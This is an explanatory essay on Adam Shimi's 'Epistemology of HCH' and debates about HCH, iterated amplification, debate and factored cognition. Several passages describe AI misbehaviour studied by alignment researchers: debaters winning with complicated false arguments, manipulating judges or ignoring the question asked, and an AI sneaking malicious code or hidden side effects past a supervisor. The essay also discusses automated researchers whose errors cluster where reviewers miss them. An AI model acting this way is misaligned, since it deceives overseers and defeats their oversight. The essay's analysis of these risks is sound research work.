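# Adam Shimi's "Epistemology of HCH" and how arguments about HCH work

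## What HCH is and what Shimi's post asks about it

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is a thought experiment from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people want. In it, a person answers questions with the help of copies of themselves, each of whom can consult further copies. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano named the idea in January 2016, in *Humans Consulting HCH*, and it has since been a reference point for several proposals about how to train AI systems. In early 2021 Adam Shimi published *Epistemology of HCH* on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical work on alignment. Shimi asks what sort of thing HCH is, and therefore what sort of argument can count for or against it.

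### The definition and its recursion

Christiano defines HCH using a person, Hugh, and a machine. Hugh can ask the machine any question, and it answers exactly as Hugh would if he had that question and the same machine. So Hugh consults a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. In discussions of HCH, H usually stands for the person at each point of this tree.

Christiano's earlier essay *Implementing our considered judgment* gives a more mathematical version of the same construction. Let J be a function that takes a question and returns an answer. Let R[Q J] be the answer Christiano would write down after a few days' work on question Q, with J available throughout. J is his considered judgment if J(Q) = R[Q J] for every question Q, or J = R[J] for short. In other words, consulting J and thinking further would not change any of its answers. "Considered judgment" is meant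 to capture what a person would conclude after ideal reflection. In the 2016 post, Christiano calls this "enlightened judgment" and offers HCH as the best way he knows to specify it precisely.

A commenter called Vaniver gave a small example under that post. Hugh is a mathematician who cannot prove a conjecture but sees that he could if he had lemmas A, B and C. He asks the machine for each. The copy of Hugh who receives A is stuck too, but could prove it from three smaller lemmas, Aa, Ab and Ac, so he asks for those. The copy who receives Aa sees a proof and writes it down. Each copy returns a proof, a disproof or, occasionally, a report that he got nowhere. The copy working on A combines the answers he receives, and Hugh does the same for the conjecture. Each copy does a modest amount of ordinary mathematics. Some of the work is wasted, because copies in different branches may prove the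 same lemma thousands of times without knowing it.

Nothing in the definition guarantees that the recursion stops. Another commenter, Richard Kennaway, asked how it ever reaches a bottom, since a perfect copy of Hugh must respond to a question just as Hugh does. Vaniver granted that some strategies fail. If Hugh passes each question on unchanged, the result is an infinite tower in which nobody does any work. Kennaway then suggested that Hugh should only ask questions "smaller" than the one he received, in some ordering that has no infinite descent. Every chain of consultations then ends after finitely many steps at a question that a copy answers unaided, and the answers above it follow one by one. Christiano's own example is chess. Hugh decides whether White wins from a position by asking about each position one move later, and the questions stop at checkmate. But a chess game can return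 to an earlier position, and a copy who overlooks this may give the loop any value when the right verdict is a draw.

Without the ordering, the equation J = R[J] can have many solutions, or none that gives a definite answer. If Hugh answers a question by repeating whatever the machine tells him, the equation reduces to J(Q) = J(Q), and every answer satisfies it. If he answers a yes-or-no question by contradicting the machine, he says yes with probability 1 − p when the machine says yes with probability p, so the only solution is a fair coin flip. Christiano appeals to Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to show that some randomized J always exists, but the theorem does not guarantee that it is unique or sensible. A commenter called cousin_it raised the possibility of a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into repeating it. Christiano conceded the general point that, unless the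 questions bottom out, fixing H leaves a whole class of solutions. Someone then has to rule out the bad ones.

Kennaway's second doubt was that a tree with shrinking questions yields only the answer Hugh would have reached alone, but faster. For someone with a few days per question, though, that speed is most of what they could ask for. In *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), Alex Zhu describes HCH as an attempt to capture what H would think about a topic given arbitrarily long to think. Whether many short stretches of thought can match one long one is a separate question. The claim that they can, or can do so well enough, is called factored cognition. It holds that hard questions can be split into small parts, each of which someone can handle while seeing little of the whole.

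### Variants, and the training proposals that aim at HCH

In weak HCH, the 2016 version, a copy can only receive a question, ask further questions and return an answer. In strong HCH, Christiano's later extension, the copies can also communicate directly and share an external memory. Zhu warns that Christiano came to use "HCH" alone for the strong version while most readers used it for the weak one. Shimi lets "HCH" stand for either because he thinks the same questions apply to both, even though the answers differ.

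Iterated amplification turns the tree into a training procedure. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) tested a version in which H splits a question into subquestions, copies of a model X answer them, and H composes a final answer, which X then learns to predict. At first X answers at random, so H is effectively working alone and X learns only the easiest answers. H can then use X's answers to handle slightly harder questions, X learns these in turn, and the process repeats. The experiments covered five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and used a hand-written algorithm as H. They show that the training loop can work, but not whether people can split up questions that matter.

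*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes HCH as the limit of the training process if the model learns by imitation. Reaching that limit would take a perfect predictor over all possible inputs, which would require infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time, so real training stops well short of it. The trained model also doesn't have to contain anything like a tree, because the splitting only generates training data and the model may learn to reach the same answers some other way.

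The other proposal Shimi has in mind is debate. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) suggested training two AI agents to argue over a question in short statements, after which a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Shimi treats HCH as the aim of both debate and amplification. The connection to debate is looser because the answer comes from a debater with a side to defend, whereas in amplification an independent copy of the model answers each subquestion.

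### Four questions in one

Shimi says he wrote the post because of confusion, including his own, about the various ways people use HCH. His example is the question "what can HCH do?", which has several meanings, each with its own assumptions. Someone who asks it may want to know how powerful the scheme is in general, which questions it can answer for a particular person, whether its answers are aligned with that person, or whether it is competitive, meaning about as capable and cheap as systems built without alignment precautions.

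An exchange under Christiano's post is a typical example. The commenter cousin_it asked what the hardest problem is that a ten-level tree could solve if each person had one day and ten queries. Such a tree would do more than a billion days of work, or roughly three million years. Christiano replied that it depends on the human, then guessed that the tree could get from no calculus to general relativity, at least if copies could pass each other pointers. cousin_it objected that one day isn't enough to become fluent in calculus. Christiano was guessing about the whole tree, while cousin_it was objecting to how much one person could do in a day, and neither addressed whether Hugh should trust the answers.

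Shimi sorts such questions using an idea from Thomas Kuhn, whose *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* describes mature sciences as working within paradigms. A paradigm defines which aspects of a phenomenon matter, how to study them and what counts as knowledge. Most research, which Kuhn calls "normal science", consists of solving puzzles that arise within the paradigm. Shimi proposes "perspectives" on HCH that do a similar job on a smaller scale, and he admits that they are more abstract than Kuhn's paradigms and cover less. A larger difference is that Kuhn's paradigms tend to replace one another, whereas Shimi thinks no single perspective is sufficient and wants researchers to keep them all. He therefore uses Kuhn to support a fairly modest claim, that an argument about HCH should be judged by a particular standard and that critics should find out which one before they attack the argument.

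### The false start

Before giving his own perspectives, Shimi rejects the view that HCH explains something, which a reader with scientific training might consider first.

1. A scientific explanation concerns a phenomenon that already occurs, such as lightning or oxidation, and researchers check it against old data and new predictions.
2. If HCH explains anything, it explains considered judgment, since that is what Christiano offers it as a specification of.
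3. Considered judgment is an ideal. Christiano defines it as the outcome of a process that nobody has run, so there are no examples of it in the world to observe.
4. Researchers therefore have nothing against which to check HCH as an explanation.

The argument depends mainly on the third premise. Psychologists can record people sleeping on decisions, consulting colleagues and changing their minds, but these records don't settle whether the premise is true. They contain judgments only a little more considered than the first reaction, and how to extrapolate from those to the ideal is what is in dispute. Shimi also doesn't spell out a dilemma about the meaning of "considered judgment". If it means whatever satisfies J = R[J], then HCH matches it more or less by construction and there is nothing to test. If it has the everyday meaning of what someone would think after ideal reflection, then HCH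 could be wrong about it, but nobody has an example to compare HCH with.

It is less clear that anyone held the view being criticized, since Christiano wrote "specify" and never "explain". The conclusion is also narrow. An experimenter can build small trees of real people and measure how well they do, but this wouldn't test HCH as a theory of considered judgment.

### Three perspectives

Shimi describes three ways of looking at HCH. The first treats it as a philosophical abstraction, a clean version of fuzzy intuitions, such as the idea that an enlightened judgment should draw on many perspectives and shouldn't change without new information. Shimi follows a suggestion by the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy that philosophers can prefer simple theories that fit intuition where it seems reliable. Intuitions then play the role that data play in the sciences, and which of them matter most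 depends on the purpose, which is to align a question-answering system.

Shimi gives the second perspective the awkward name "intermediary alignment scheme" and explains it by contrast with coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to define what someone truly wants as what they would want with all the facts, enough time and a good knowledge of their own biases. That proposal gives builders a target but no hint of how to build something that meets it, whereas HCH has a structure they can try to approximate. The third perspective treats HCH as a model of computation, like the Turing machine. Nobody can prove theorems about H if H is specified only as a "cooperative" and "reasonable" person, so the theorist replaces H with a formal object.

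| Perspective | What HCH is | Questions that matter | What counts as evidence (partly inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophical abstraction | A precise stand-in for considered judgment, for the purpose of aligning a question-answerer | Which intuitions about considered judgment matter for that purpose, and does HCH respect them? | Fit with clear cases, counterexamples, simplicity |
| Intermediary alignment scheme | An ideal for builders to approximate | How closely can a program approximate it, how capable is the result, and what does it cost? | Trials with small trees of people; the performance and cost of trained models |
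| Model of computation | A formal system with a Turing machine or an oracle (a black box that answers a class of questions in one step) as H | What can it compute, at what cost, and how does it compare with other models? | Proofs: algorithms, impossibility results, simulations of one model by another |

Shimi states the second and third columns outright. The last column is partly an inference from his remarks on method and from the work he picks to illustrate each row. For the first row he picks Joe Collman's Question-Ignoring Argument, according to which an altruistic H may answer a more important question than the one asked. For the other two rows he picks the experiments of the research organisation Ought, in which participants see only a small part of a task, and Abram Demski's treatment of HCH as a reflective oracle. Shimi adds that most research draws on more than one perspective.

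Rohin Shah's summary of the post in his weekly Alignment Newsletter matches the table's first and third rows, apart from details, but differs from Shimi on the second. Shah describes HCH under this perspective as a scheme that "arguably would be aligned if we could build it". Shimi's text has no "arguably". Someone taking this perspective assumes that HCH is aligned and asks only how to realise it in a program and whether that would take too many resources. If a trial with real people produced fluent, confident and harmful advice, the result would be evidence against the scheme on Shah's wording, whereas on Shimi's it would be relevant only to the first row, not the second.

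Shimi's division is tidier, but it is hard to maintain once somebody has to choose H. In Hubinger's assessment of amplification by imitation, alignment depends on which people are in the tree and what policy they follow, and capability depends on whether they can break hard tasks into easier ones. Christiano had already noted in the 2016 post that the two conflict: a more guarded human makes the system less capable and more likely to reflect that human's interests. A builder who tries to improve performance by telling H to be less guarded therefore reopens the question that the second perspective treats as settled.

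The false start is a small example of a problem that Shimi went on to pursue for alignment research as a whole. He compares the field to the search for a cure for a disease that has not yet appeared, with no patients to examine and no way to test a drug. Human-level AI did not exist when he wrote, so methods from science and engineering could still help, but without the checks that make them dependable elsewhere. He advised researchers to say which way of producing knowledge an argument relies on, and to borrow more of these ways, particularly from theoretical computer science. He reads the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an AI system's competence does not settle its goals, the way complexity theorists read their "barrier" results. On this reading, the thesis shows that one popular kind of argument for optimism cannot succeed by itself, but it does not predict what will happen. Shimi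 also set himself two months of training in such tools. The resulting essays, under the title *Becoming Stronger as Epistemologist*, cover topics ranging from the role of analogy in the birth of thermodynamics to how to build intuition pumps.

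## HCH as a definition of a person's considered judgment

HCH, read as a definition of considered judgment, can be tested against intuitions about particular cases, much as the definition of knowledge as true belief is tested against lucky guesses. This holds even though nobody has ever seen a fully considered judgment. Shimi takes the method from Vanessa Kosoy, who counts intuition as reliable in cases that are simple, familiar or already well analysed. A theorist with a simple theory that fits those cases then applies it to new ones and asks whether its verdicts become intuitive after enough reflection, so a theory can survive a clash with first impressions.

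### Clear cases and awkward ones

HCH is a simple definition that fits in a sentence or two. It also fits one of the intuitions Shimi mentions, that a considered judgment shouldn't change without new information, because consulting the machine again never changes an answer. This requirement is weak, because a "universal answer" that brainwashes its readers into repeating it would also make H's judgments perfectly stable. In *Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano says he thinks this extreme case is unlikely, since he can answer some questions directly and wouldn't fall back on such an answer. Shimi's other intuition is that a considered judgment draws on many perspectives, and HCH satisfies it only if Hugh thinks to ask for them.

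A four-year-old with the machine is a more awkward case. Christiano expects the child's considered judgment about political economy to be about as good as the child's first reaction, and he expects the child to still play terrible chess. A smarter version of us might think the same about our own considered judgment. Christiano replies that there is a good chance adults have passed a threshold he calls universality. They know to ask "How should I approach this question?", and a few days gives them time to use the answer.

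To argue for the threshold, Zhu supposes that someone with an IQ of 180 who knows only arithmetic could prove Fermat's Last Theorem in 2,000 years, and that each 20-point drop in IQ makes progress 100 times slower. Someone with an IQ of 120 could then prove the theorem in 2 billion years. The factor of 100 is a guess, and the argument gives no reason why it should hold between adults but break down somewhere above a four-year-old. Mathematics is also a favourable example, because a person can check a proof that took a genius to find.

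Christiano's last awkward case is a question about the exact weight of Mars. HCH can answer only as accurately as H's information allows, which is a counterexample if "enlightened" means "correct". Christiano doubts that this matters. He wants a machine that consults his considered judgment about what to do, and "run an experiment" is then a good answer. The machine would have to run the experiment under any definition. Shimi makes a similar point more generally, that HCH may violate intuitions that don't matter for aligning a question-answerer. This is reasonable, but it lets HCH's defenders call any counterexample irrelevant after the fact, so counterexamples are a serious test only if the defenders say beforehand which intuitions matter.

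Kosoy's second step is harder to carry out. Someone would have to know HCH's verdict on a new moral question before finding out whether people come to accept it over time, and nobody can run the tree. Philosophers can only reason about what sort of answer HCH would give.

### Properties by stipulation and properties by argument

The definition of coherent extrapolated volition includes full information, enough time and self-knowledge. HCH is a procedure, so someone has to argue that it has such properties. Shimi made this point in a later forum thread, after another participant asked where people had got the idea that HCH has the same benefits as a person thinking for a long time. Christiano replied that HCH has these benefits if all goes well, and that nobody knows whether it will. He added that it is also unclear what "a human thinking 10,000 years" means, or whether such a person would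 stay aligned.

So neither definition guarantees good judgment. Critics can question whether the idealised person in coherent extrapolated volition is well defined, since someone who learns the facts in a different order may end up wanting different things. HCH is a well-defined procedure, but critics can question whether it produces good judgments, and using HCH to answer them would be circular. In the 2016 post, Christiano hopes that buildable approximations will agree with a person's enlightened judgment, for instance as evaluated by HCH. That is a sensible test for an approximation, but HCH itself passes trivially because it is being compared with itself.

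### The argument by induction

The main reason to expect good answers from HCH is an argument by induction. H answers the simplest questions well without help, and he answers a harder question well if he gets good answers to the subquestions he asks. If every subquestion is simpler than the question it came from, good answers at the bottom produce good answers one level up, and so on to the top. The argument is strongest in cases like Christiano's chess example, because anyone who knows the rules can recognise checkmate.

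Outside chess, the answers at the bottom of the tree are less reliable. Zhu recalls Christiano saying that in tasks such as translation, a person at some point has to rely on the fact that X commonly leads to Y, without breaking it down further. Such answers are often but not always right. For moral questions, the answers at the bottom are H's gut reactions, and a definition of considered judgment was supposed to settle, among other things, whether those reactions are any good.

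Good sub-answers can fail to produce a good answer even when everyone is competent and means well. In one of Zhu's examples, an operator wants to increase YouTube's revenue. One group of helpers proposes increasing the number of views, and another group pursues this skilfully without understanding how it relates to revenue, for instance by counting every view three times. The second group has done what it was asked, but the first group made a mistake in passing on the goal, and the second group doesn't know enough to notice it.

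Zhu accepts that, by default, the last person in a hundred layers of well-meaning delegation would be working towards a badly distorted version of the original aim. He answers that each layer has to preserve corrigibility, which he describes as alignment plus extreme caution about whether one is aligned and cautious enough. A corrigible helper who is unsure what the operator would approve of asks before going on. Christiano hopes that somewhat corrigible agents will want to become more corrigible, which would make errors shrink from layer to layer. Zhu presents this as an intuition and reports that Christiano would be far more pessimistic about the whole programme if it were false.

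The induction also requires "good" to mean the same thing at every level. If it means "almost certainly right", the final answer becomes less reliable with each added level. Take a tree of 1,111 people in four levels, where everyone above the bottom asks ten questions (1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000). Suppose each person errs independently 0.1% of the time and the final answer depends on every other answer. The chance that everyone is right is 0.999^1,111, or about 33%. With a fifth level, it falls to about 1 in 67,000.

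Errors usually do less damage on real questions, and the copies can check one another. If three copies answer each question and the majority answer is used, the error rate per question drops from 0.1% to about 0.0003%, and the four-level tree is entirely right 99.7% of the time. Zhu uses the term "reliability amplification" for combining agents who are right, say, 80% of the time into a group that is right as often as one likes. Christiano compares it to computing on faulty hardware, where the question is whether the checking step introduces more errors than it fixes. His intuition is that careful people can remove errors faster than they make them.

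The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but copies of one person are about as far from independent as reasoners can be. Suppose a tenth of the errors come from blind spots that every copy shares, so that all the copies are wrong together on 0.01% of questions. Then the four-level tree is entirely right at most 89% of the time, however many copies vote. Adding a fifth level lowers that maximum back to 33%.

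Shared blind spots also do more damage when somebody is searching for a persuasive answer. Christiano notes that a brute-force search may find a solution that is very persuasive but inaccurate. Geoffrey Irving gave a related example in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes had people debate physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. One winning strategy was to present a complicated false argument whose flaw neither debater could find. The honest debater could say there must be a mistake somewhere, and the liar would reply that it should then be possible to point to it. Irving thinks amplification is open to the same problem. Extra copies of H don't help if H can't find the flaw.

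*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises a similar worry about AI agents that do alignment research. Optimisation pressure concentrates their mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them, and their outputs may be more correlated than those of human researchers because the agents share weights, data and training. The forum version adds that debate and similar methods have no good way to combine correlated evidence. HCH is the extreme case, because every reviewer is the same person as the author.

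### When the best answer doesn't answer the question

The induction assumes that a copy who receives a question will answer it. Shortly before Shimi's post, Joe Collman argued in *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won't answer your question* (2021) that this assumption fails in debate. His Question-Ignoring Argument supposes very capable debaters and a human judge who cares about consequences.

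1. Whatever the official question is, such a judge is really deciding which verdict would be best for the world.
2. If enough is at stake, the judge will act on that and set aside the instruction to pick the better answer.
3. With optimal debaters there is always enough at stake, because timely information from them is worth so much.
4. The most valuable information usually has nothing to do with the question.
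5. The judge learns this information whichever side wins. But the verdict is also a training signal, so the judge can vote for the valuable answer in order to get more like it.

In Collman's example, Alice and Bob respond to the question "What is 2 + 2?" Alice answers 4. Bob instead describes a practical way to reduce existential risk and argues that choosing his answer would do the most good. He could have written "4" first, but if answers have a length limit, even that takes up space he could use for something better.

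Collman is more than 99% confident that this is an issue for optimal play, but less sure what it means in practice. He would be fine with a fully trained system that always volunteered the most useful information. He worries about training, because developers could no longer steer the system by choosing its questions. Debaters would also have more room for dishonest answers, and he suspects that a radical plan to save the world appeals to most judges more than a plea to follow the rules.

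One objection is that the judge could follow the rules now and ask for the plan tomorrow. Collman replies that much would be lost in the meantime. By his very rough estimate, the expansion of the universe puts about two stars out of reach every second, and he expects the losses from existential risk to be far larger. He finds it more plausible that a judge would follow the rules to avoid spoiling the training. But he thinks this mainly supports rewarding direct answers some of the time, and a debater can argue that a trivial question isn't one of the cases where the judge needs to do so.

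Collman considers several fixes and is mostly unhappy with them. Developers could throw away the output of every debate that a human judges, but the verdict would still influence later answers. They could find a judge who follows rules on principle, whom Collman calls Kant 2.0. But debaters might talk this judge out of his principles, and Collman wouldn't want a system based on the values of someone they couldn't persuade. An additional agent could argue for the rules, but if a winning argument existed, optimal debaters would have anticipated it and answered the question. Restricting debates to yes-or-no questions would work in practice but would make the system much less useful. Collman concludes that reliable answers from highly capable debaters seem to require a non-human judge, and he doesn't know how to get one he would trust.

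A commenter objected that the judge can use Bob's plan and still mark "4" as the correct answer. Collman agreed, so his argument depends on the training signal. He compared the judge to someone in a burning building who has asked when to have lunch. One debater says there is a fire and the other suggests one o'clock, and almost anyone would want to encourage the first. The commenter also argued that if rewarding Bob is bad overall, a rational judge would refuse to do it, so the argument needs a judge whom debaters can manipulate. Collman answered that picking the non-answer is sometimes right, which makes the cases where it is wrong harder to spot, since a non-answer is no longer a sign that something has gone wrong. That claim is more modest than the one in his title, and easier to defend. He also expected that, if the training signal were the only convincing reason to ignore questions,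 debaters who knew training had ended would go back to answering them.

Shimi applies the argument to HCH in one sentence, replacing the judge with an altruistic H, and takes no position on whether it is correct. He likes it as an example of the right kind of argument, because it tests HCH against the intuition that a considered judgment about a question should answer that question.

The argument changes more than Shimi mentions when it is applied to HCH. HCH has no verdict and no training signal, so the fifth step drops out. The commenter's reply does too, because H's answer is all that anyone receives. Space is hardly a problem, since Christiano's version allows answers of up to a gigabyte, so H can write "4" and add his plan for the world below it. The conflict becomes serious only if the question is hard enough to use up H's few days, or if a straight answer would do harm.

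A commenter in a later discussion of amplification described a case where it would. H is asked for the capital of France, knowing that the output "42" will save the world and any other output will doom it. An H with good values writes 42. The commenter pointed out that people trust HCH because it imitates a good person. If they would prefer a meeker system that sticks to its task, they want it to stop imitating that person in these cases, and they need another reason to trust it.

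Collman himself put off applying his argument to HCH, partly because Zhu's FAQ warns readers to picture a corrigible assistant in the boxes rather than a human. This would be something like a question-answering system that has learned about the world from Wikipedia and that its trainers have kept too limited to be dangerous. Such an assistant may not try to save the world unasked, in which case the Question-Ignoring Argument would not apply. The assistant may also be a better thing to build, but it is hard to see why its answers should count as Hugh's considered judgment, so the substitution weakens HCH as a definition. Zhu tells readers to expect only that the amplified assistant will think in ways they approve of, not that it will reason as they do or reach the conclusions they would have reached.

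### Whether human reasoning is a good target

Wei Dai, who has debated these proposals with Christiano for years, doubts that human reasoning is worth idealising in this way. In a 2023 forum discussion of Superalignment, OpenAI's project to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher within four years, he asked for positive arguments that HCH is good. He also invited people to guess how future historians would explain why HCH had been a good target when human reasoning is so unreliable. As evidence of that unreliability, he cited people's overconfidence on almost every topic, including ethics, and the fact that most professional decision theorists apparently take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. In that puzzle, a reliable predictor has put a fortune in one box only if it expected the player to leave the other box alone. Those theorists would reply that taking both boxes is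 correct, but the example still supports his doubt, because specialists have argued about the puzzle for decades without settling it.

In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Wei Dai compares philosophy to a kind of Turing machine that may revise its earlier output. The machine can eventually settle on the right answer, but an observer never knows whether it has done so yet. This is awkward for HCH because each copy must answer after a few days, and the copy who receives the answer can't tell whether more thought would have reversed it.

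Wei Dai's question was a response to Christiano's remark that one approach to alignment "doesn't depend on goodness of HCH". Christiano was describing how Jan Leike, one of the project's leaders, hoped to make recursive reward modelling safe. In that method, AI assistants help people evaluate the work of other AI systems. Christiano said that Leike's argument relies instead on claims about offence and defence between teams of weak agents and strong agents. Leike framed this as whether a smart AI could sneak something malicious, such as a piece of code, past a motivated human supervisor with a similarly smart AI to help. A supervisor might win that contest without being wise about ethics or decision theory. But Christiano's remark doesn't answer Wei Dai's question. He was contrasting Leike's argument with the one for iterated amplification, which implies that iterated amplification does depend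 on HCH being good.

More recent theory still relies on a human judge but no longer assumes that the judge is always right. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, treats debate as a shortcut for a computation too large to run in full. The computation is typically a recursive tree with human answers at its leaves, much like HCH. Sampling enough answers can deal with random errors, but not with systematic ones. The proposal therefore assumes that the person is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions from some distribution, and that nobody knows which ones. The debater who attacks a claim may overwrite the person's answers on up to that fraction of questions. If both debaters have unlimited ability, the claim wins only if some argument for it survives any such set of errors.

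How often people err depends on the distribution of questions. They might be right about 99.9% of the questions they normally meet, while skilled debaters steer them towards strange questions that fall almost entirely in the other 0.1%. The error rate in the 1,111-person example would then be a poor guide to the tree. A commenter asked how anyone could measure ε when the important questions have no known answers. The respondent said that larger teams with more expertise and time could give some idea. Failing that, developers could raise ε until the system stopped making progress on its task and then lower it a little, which the respondent admitted "isn't amazing". ε would then reflect how much error the method can allow for, regardless of how often people actually go wrong.

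In practice, AI models now do much of the judging. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the leading companies plan to have models supervise themselves as they get stronger, and that nobody can yet prove, even in a toy setting, that any of the methods in use would keep working at scale. He says the hope is that a model that starts out close enough to good behaviour will guide its own training towards better behaviour. This is also an induction, but it uses a stronger model at each step, while HCH uses another copy of the same person. Irving thinks nobody knows whether the inductive step holds for these models.

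## HCH as a target for systems that can be built

In the second perspective of *Epistemology of HCH*, HCH as an "intermediary alignment scheme", Shimi sets aside by assumption whether H's judgment is worth idealising. The remaining questions are about building something like HCH: how closely a program can approximate it and how competitive the result would be.

### Three approximations

In his 2016 post, Christiano lists three systems that someone might be able to build. He defines each through a human who consults that same system:

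- HCHᴾ is a prediction algorithm P's prediction of what the human would say after consulting HCHᴾ.
- max-HCHᴬ is the output of a reinforcement learning algorithm A that seeks the highest evaluation from a human who has consulted max-HCHᴬ.
- HCHᵐᵃʳᵏᵉᵗ is a market's prediction of what the human will say after consulting HCHᵐᵃʳᵏᵉᵗ.

HCHᴾ differs from P's prediction of HCH, which would be P's best guess at what Hugh would say with help from perfect copies. If Hugh needs two facts to answer a question and P gets one of them wrong, HCHᴾ predicts what Hugh would say after hearing the wrong fact, so even a flawless prediction of Hugh gives a bad answer. Christiano expects HCHᴾ to make worse predictions but to be easier to implement. It is probably easier because a trainer can sit a real Hugh in front of the real P and record what he says, but nobody can record an answer from HCH. A commenter, Rafael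 Harth, describes building HCHᴾ in stages, much like iterated amplification. P first learns to predict the human's unaided answers, and each later stage adds another round of training. HCHᴾ is the limit after infinitely many rounds.

None of the three can be more capable than the algorithm or market it uses. Christiano's intuition is that max-HCHᴬ can probably match its learner, while the other two probably fall short. He doesn't say why, but one plausible reason is that a predictor must output Hugh's answer even if it could find a better one, whereas a reinforcement learner can output any answer Hugh rates highly.

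That freedom is also a risk, as Eliezer Yudkowsky explains in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. A developer who trains a system to write a program that solves Rubik's Cubes can easily test whether the program solves them, but it is much harder to test that the program does nothing else, such as manipulating the computer's memory to send out phone signals. An exact imitation of a good person avoids this problem because its outputs have only the properties the person's own would have.

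Whether an inexact imitation of a human can be trusted depends on the kind of error it makes. Yudkowsky would largely trust a system that behaved just like Christiano with five fewer IQ points. He wouldn't trust one that merely passed for human in conversation, since it could do anything a human can't detect. He also thinks it is harder to imitate a person exactly than to outperform them. For example, it is easier to build a Go program that beats the nineteenth-century master Shusaku than one whose games a scholar would mistake for his. Christiano replied that he doesn't find perfect imitation plausible and isn't relying on it. He would have a smarter overseer examine the weaker agent's reasoning, and would search for situations in which the agent is likely to behave badly. He considers both problems hard.

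Nobody can say whether a program is close enough to HCH without deciding which errors matter. That is a question about alignment, so it creates a difficulty for Shimi's division of labour.

### Guarded humans

Christiano's remark that a more guarded human makes the system safer but less capable raises a second difficulty. Suppose Hugh asks for a bridge design and receives 300 pages that he can't check in a few days. If he is guarded, he rejects the design and settles for a simpler bridge that he understands. If he is less guarded, he approves it, and the result could be a better bridge or a disaster, depending on the design. Every copy of Hugh follows the same policy, so a small change in how much he trusts his helpers affects the whole tree.

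Shimi could reply that researchers should first choose a person and a set of instructions as H, then argue that HCH with this H is aligned, and only then measure what it can do. This is coherent, but much of the work of improving a real system is changing the instructions, and each change produces a different HCH from the one they argued was aligned. Christiano leaves open whether a prudent human can get both safety and capability.

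### A billion days of work

In 2018, Christiano guessed that a ten-level tree might start without calculus and arrive at general relativity. This is a claim about capability, and nobody has tested it. About 90% of the tree's 1.1 billion days belong to copies on the bottom level, who have nobody to ask, and no copy has more than a day to learn anything. The guess also assumes pointers, which let a copy refer to something without passing on its contents. With pointers, a copy could work with a theory too long to read in a day by having other copies read the relevant parts.

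Christiano's guess is informative about his intuitions but is hardly evidence about HCH. The commenter cousin_it asked for the reasoning behind it and suggested that Christiano describe a typical day for people at each level, but got no reply in the discussion. The guess also doesn't specify whether the people have textbooks or must invent calculus themselves, or what they would have to produce to count as having reached general relativity. It implies nothing about a tree small enough to try. If 111 people on three levels failed to learn calculus, Christiano could reasonably say that he never expected them to. He admitted that it's hard to know and that most people are less optimistic.

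Yudkowsky put a similar problem to him. The people in the tree are clever, start the day knowing only arithmetic and understand algebra by the end of it. Yudkowsky asked how they could ever invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that uses second derivatives. Yudkowsky chose this example because he thinks no everyday metaphor explains it well enough for someone without calculus to use it. He grants that the people could carry out the steps of a program that invents it, but then they wouldn't understand what they were doing, and their good intentions wouldn't influence the result. So for Yudkowsky, how a tree becomes capable also determines whether it stays aligned.

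Christiano answered that the obvious way to convince him was to "actually run the experiment", though not with that task, which was far beyond the machine learning of the time. He thought he and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether people can break up cognitive work, and hoped to find simple tasks on which they would predict different results.

### Judging film reviews one step at a time

Ought's factored cognition experiments attempted this kind of test. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, the report Shimi cites, Ought (2020) asked whether people could judge a claim about a film review without reading the review.

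For each of 51 reviews by the critic Roger Ebert, an expert read the whole text and wrote a claim that was at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert then built a case for the claim out of subclaims and supporting quotations, and a second expert added quotations that undermined it. Each judge saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to hold. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed. Ought analysed the 49 cases in which at least four people had judged every step, with 2,722 judgments in all.

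Participants who saw only the claim guessed correctly for 20 of the 51 claims. With quotations attached directly to the claim, the method gave the right answer for 33 of 51, or 65%. With subclaims in between, it gave the right answer for 34 of 49, or 69%, accepting 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones. Rejecting all 49 claims would have scored 51%. Ought couldn't tell whether adding subclaims had helped, and it had chosen the rules for combining judgments after seeing the data.

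Those rules show Christiano's trade-off on a small scale. One rule accepted a claim only if nearly the most sceptical judge of each step gave that step more than 29%. Under this rule, 90% of the accepted claims were true, but the method accepted only 38% of the true claims. A looser rule accepted 50% of the true claims, but only 60% of the claims it accepted were true. Shimi says that nobody should judge these experiments by what they show about alignment, because their perspective takes alignment for granted. But half of the claims were false, an expert had built a case for each false claim, and Ought cared most about not accepting them. It is hard to classify whether a tree of well-meaning people can be misled as a question of capability alone.

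Many of the mistakes happened because the relevant evidence didn't fit into one step. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "kids" and "brats", which Ebert meant as a comment on their maturity. Other remarks in the review suggested that the activists were older, and that one was a college graduate, but the second expert couldn't fit enough of this evidence into a 200-character quotation. Larger trees might help, as Ought hoped, and so might letting the second expert argue in their own words.

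The experiment also gave participants an easier task than HCH would. The people who divided up each argument had read the whole review, and the participants only checked the pieces. In HCH, a copy with no more time than the others has to divide the argument.

### Whether people can split problems well

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks dividing a problem well is the hard part. In his experience working in and around organisations as they tried to grow, people rarely find a good way to divide a problem that nobody has divided before. Production lines and competitive markets divide some problems well, but an alignment strategy that relies on dividing problems needs a good division for every subproblem, and one failure could spoil the whole strategy.

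Extra copies of Hugh don't necessarily help. If he can't tell a real expert from a prestigious fake, he probably can't tell who else could, so he can't delegate the choice. And if his question doesn't quite express what he wants, the copies below him may competently solve the wrong problem.

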